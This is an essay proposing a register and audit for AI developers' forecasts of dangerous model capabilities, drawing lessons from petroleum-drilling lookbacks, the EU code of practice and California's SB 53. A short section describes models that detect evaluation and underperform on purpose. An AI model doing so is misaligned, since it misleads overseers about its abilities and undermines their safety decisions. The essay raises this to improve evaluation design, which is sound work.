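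Safeguards may prevent the harm a developer forecasts, so the developer can record two forecasts. The first is about what the model can do with safeguards off, which a test can settle. The second is about harm and can be conditional, such as the chance that criminals use the model to break into a hospital network within a year if the developer releases it without a filter. If the developer keeps the filter on, the auditor leaves the second forecast unscored.

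Most conditional forecasts would go unscored, and the scored ones would be a biased sample. Developers would leave out safeguards mainly when they had private reasons to think a model harmless, so even well-judged forecasts would look alarmist. Alexander describes the general problem that whatever causes the condition may also affect the outcome.

One way around this is to replay events with a single change. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Testers can do something similar on a cyber range by running the same attack on the same simulated hospital with the model's filters on and then off. In biology, the nearest equivalent is a randomised trial like Active Site's. These methods can test forecasts of simulated or partial harm,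 but forecasts of actual catastrophes will mostly remain untested. A register should keep those forecasts separate so that years without a catastrophe do not improve anyone's score.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike rock that is about to be drilled, a model might change its behavior when it is tested. The entry on deception in the glossary of the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU code includes a model detecting that it is being evaluated and underperforming.

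Tests that miss some of the abilities models have could make a bad forecaster look good. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a model has a certain ability in each of 100 cases. The models have the ability in 60 cases but show it in only 40. The forecaster appears perfectly calibrated, although the forecasts were 20 points too low.

Testers can make the test resemble ordinary use, train the model specifically on the task, compare the result with what users later report, and repeat the test when better methods become available. These steps may uncover abilities that the first test missed, but they cannot prove that none remain. Results that show an ability are therefore more conclusive than results that fail to show one, and an audit should report the two separately. Of the differences from drilling, this one has the least satisfactory remedy.

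### Caution and calibration

A developer may prepare for a dangerous ability that it considers unlikely. Suppose that missing the ability does 20 times as much harm as adding safeguards that prove unnecessary. Adding safeguards is worthwhile whenever the chance of the ability exceeds 1 ÷ (20 + 1), or about 5%.

Now suppose the developer gives each of 100 models a 10% chance of having the ability and adds the safeguards to all of them. Ten turn out to need the safeguards. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but an auditor who treated every precaution as a prediction would count 90 errors. The policy was also sensible, because the unnecessary safeguards cost 90 units and doing nothing would have cost 200. Lantern was likewise worth drilling even though it would probably fail.

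A register should therefore record the probability and the threshold for action separately. If staff inflate the probability to be safe, later lookbacks will show too many false alarms, and managers may start to discount real warnings, just as oil executives discounted inflated volume estimates.

Developers could build the extra caution into the safety margin that the EU code calls for when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to the European Commission's text, the margin should take account of weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things. Developers can't account for historical accuracy without some kind of lookback.

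### What to record

Several parts of an audit already exist as proposals. Costa's "forecast packet" covers six subjects:

- the exact target
- the version of the test and its link to earlier versions
- the model, tools, judge and computing budget
- the data behind any trend, including what is missing
- how far the sources depend on one another
- a scoring plan that nobody changes afterwards

The judge belongs on the list because replacing an AI system that grades answers can change the scores even if the answers stay the same. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives a similar reason for recording the benchmark version. It found that some developers had significantly modified public benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes.

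Other proposals concern timing and independence. *Reproducibility* (2025) proposes that AI research venues require preregistration, a public record of predictions made before an experiment. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting tests, records whether developers publicly registered a test's design before building it. Registering the design would stop them from choosing the tasks afterwards, but it would not record what result they expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

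Petroleum regulators offer two practical examples. Norway's form covers forecast ranges and causes of failure, but operators file it after drilling. Mexico's regulator published forecasts before drilling, but without ranges or a definition of success. An AI register could use Norway's fuller form and publish the forecasts in advance, as Mexico did. This proposal and the rules below on unreleased models, retests and causes are inferences from the drilling record.

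The register should keep every forecast, including those for models that the developer never releases. Suppose a developer correctly gives 20 models a 30% chance each of crossing a threshold. Six cross it, and the developer withholds four of those as too dangerous. If the register covered only the 16 released models, it would show two crossings, or 12.5%, and the developer's forecasts would look far too high.

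Public lists of AI predictions show how much selection matters. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" claims. By September it had settled five of its 11 claims, of which only one had come true. The misses included predictions that AI would surpass any human by the end of 2025 and would write 90% of code. Todd selected different forecasts and found that most were too low. Both lists may be accurate. Bold claims by executives attract attention, and Todd also found that company leaders were a little too optimistic. Events they expected in six months took six to 18.

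A few researchers have promised to report all their results. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists 11 predictions about models due for release over the following months, including how readily the models would give advice when restraint was more appropriate. The researchers promised to report each result, "win or lose", but acknowledge that they did not register the predictions with a third party, so readers have to trust the dates they give.

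Each forecast also needs a reference for comparison, such as a continuation of the recent trend, though beating a reference does not make a forecast good. The scorer should fix the formula in advance, because an analyst who picks the trend line later can make almost any forecaster look skilful. AI systems could provide a second reference with little effort. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters scored slightly better than the ten best AI forecasters, but the gap could easily have been luck. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse, so the choice of system matters. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, and Todd's own "continuation of trend" proved too slow.

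### A specimen record

The following invented record continues the earlier example of a developer whose model completed 45 of 100 tasks that involve breaking into practice networks. The developer's last three models completed 21, 33 and 45 tasks at six-month intervals. Another year at the same pace would bring the score to 69.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date recorded | 15 December 2026, before any testing |
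| Question | Will the model complete at least 80 of the 100 tasks? |
| Model class | The developer's most capable model that finishes training by the deadline, released or not |
| Elicitation budget | Five attempts per task, $50 of computing per attempt, a listed set of tools, two weeks' preparation by three engineers, safeguards off |
| Deadline | 15 December 2027, with testing complete within 30 days |
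| Resolution rule | One success in five attempts completes a task; unfinished attempts count as failures; an outside evaluator runs the tasks and keeps them private |
| Developer's forecast | 35% chance of 80 or more; P90 60, P50 75, P10 90 |
| Trend-based reference | 20% chance of 80 or more; P90 52, P50 69, P10 86 |
| Threshold for action | Add stronger safeguards if the chance exceeds 5% |
| First result | 10 January 2028: 76 tasks, so the answer is no |
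| Squared error | Developer 0.12, reference 0.04 |
| Retest | July 2028: same model and budget, better instructions, 84 tasks |
| Cause of the difference | Elicitation: the first instructions did not tell the model to keep notes between attempts |

The first result is almost exactly the developer's P50, but the trend scores better on the yes-or-no question because its probability was lower and the event did not happen. The retest reverses this ranking. If the answer were yes, the developer's squared error would be 0.42 and the trend's would be 0.64.

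The register therefore has to specify in advance which test counts. The first test is the better choice for the official score, since the forecast was about a test by a certain date. If scores rise by an average of eight tasks on retests, the developer should include at least that much in its safety margin for the next model. Norway's lookbacks use only early estimates of each discovery, so they miss this kind of correction.

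A stated cause is useful only if the form requires enough detail. In its study of dry wells, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate could separate traps into only two broad types because operators had reported so little about them. A form for AI forecasts could distinguish between faster or slower progress than expected, weak elicitation, a faulty or altered test, a change of release plans and an unclear rule. Unlike the decision tree for dry holes, it should let the scorer mark more than one cause.

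The audit should also allow "no cause found", since about one result in five will fall outside the P90–P10 range even when the forecaster is well calibrated. Without that option, staff will invent reasons for bad luck and adjust their next forecasts to fit. The developer could be required to explain only the results outside that range and any events that happened after it had given them less than a 10% chance.

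### Who could keep the register

The EU code comes closest to requiring the forecasts. Developers who sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that this makes companies decide in advance which levels are unacceptable, instead of using their discretion close to release. The tiers could serve as the criteria for judging whether a forecast came true.

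Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these obligations, receives the unredacted framework, including the estimate. Every update has a date, a version number and an explanation of the changes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template that helps companies write such frameworks, was updated in August and has a section for current forecasts called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" (METR, 2025).

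The AI Office could turn these estimates into a register by asking every signatory for P90, P50 and P10 dates, keeping the old versions and scoring them. The code requires none of this, and it says the office should treat information about future developments as subject to change. The lead drafters asked for a foresight unit in the AI Office, staffed by people with strong technical records. They did not propose that the unit score forecasts, but it would be well suited to do so.

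Scoring predicted dates only for thresholds that have already been crossed can make a good forecaster look biased. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten thresholds a median arrival time of two years. After one year, any thresholds crossed so far were crossed earlier than the median, so the forecaster seems to have expected slower progress than occurred. The AI Office could avoid this by also asking for the probability that a model will cross each threshold by a fixed date, and scoring every answer on that date.

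California's law on advanced AI, *SB 53*, covers some of the gaps. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the involvement of any outside evaluators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, usually every three months, according to a California Legislature analysis. These summaries could cover models that the public never sees, but they are assessments rather than forecasts, and the agency would need outside help to score them.

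Independent evaluators could run the tests. Under the EU code, developers should give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers are exempt if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. They normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. Evaluators could use this access to retest models after release. To cover unreleased models, a register would need private agreements such as the one that let METR review Anthropic's internal risk report.

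### Secrecy, gaming and cost

A forecast can reveal a company's plans, and the elicitation method used to get a result may help someone misuse a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. Both existing legal routes allow secrecy. The EU code protects commercial information, and *SB 53* provides a confidential channel and exempts the risk summaries from public-records requests.

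A developer could prove the date of a secret forecast by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. If the developer first added random text to the file, nobody could work out the forecast from the code. Changing a single word later would produce a different code. The scorer could publish the number of forecasts, the average probability, the success rate and the coverage each year. It could then publish the full records a year or two after the deadline. Norway's limit of up to 20 years would be too long for AI, since by then nobody would be using the same models or forecasting methods.

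Developers could cheat with sealed forecasts. A developer could deposit one forecast that gives an event a 5% chance and another that gives the same event 95%, then open whichever turns out better. The register should number every deposit and count any unopened one as a failure. A developer could also fill the register with near-certainties, such as a 99% chance that a new model will beat the old one. The trend-based reference would score just as well on these, so they would show no skill. Having the scorer choose the questions would be better still.

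Unlike oil companies, AI developers can also influence the result. A developer that gave its model a 10% chance of reaching a threshold could delay the model past the deadline or test it half-heartedly. An outside tester would solve the testing problem but not the delays. Having staff answer the same questions about other companies' models would help with the delays and take little extra work. If the register led to bonuses for accuracy, forecasters would have an incentive to widen their ranges, as they did under Amoco's reward.

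An audit would cost little in paperwork, and most of the money would go to tests. A run on a finished cyber range may cost only a few hundred dollars, while a laboratory trial like Active Site's costs almost $2 million. Developers and governments already pay for many of these tests, so an audit would mainly add the cost of the retests and the independent scorer. For the expensive trials, an auditor could collect many forecasts and test a few chosen at random.

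First Proof already has several features that a pilot would need. It tests every system within a few days, allows one attempt per problem, has about 30 experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them, and publishes the logs and costs. Its next batch is planned for the first half of January 2027. Mathematics problems don't test dangerous capabilities, and ten results from one batch would be strongly correlated. But anyone who recorded forecasts before that batch could try out the form, the budget rule and the scoring within a few weeks.
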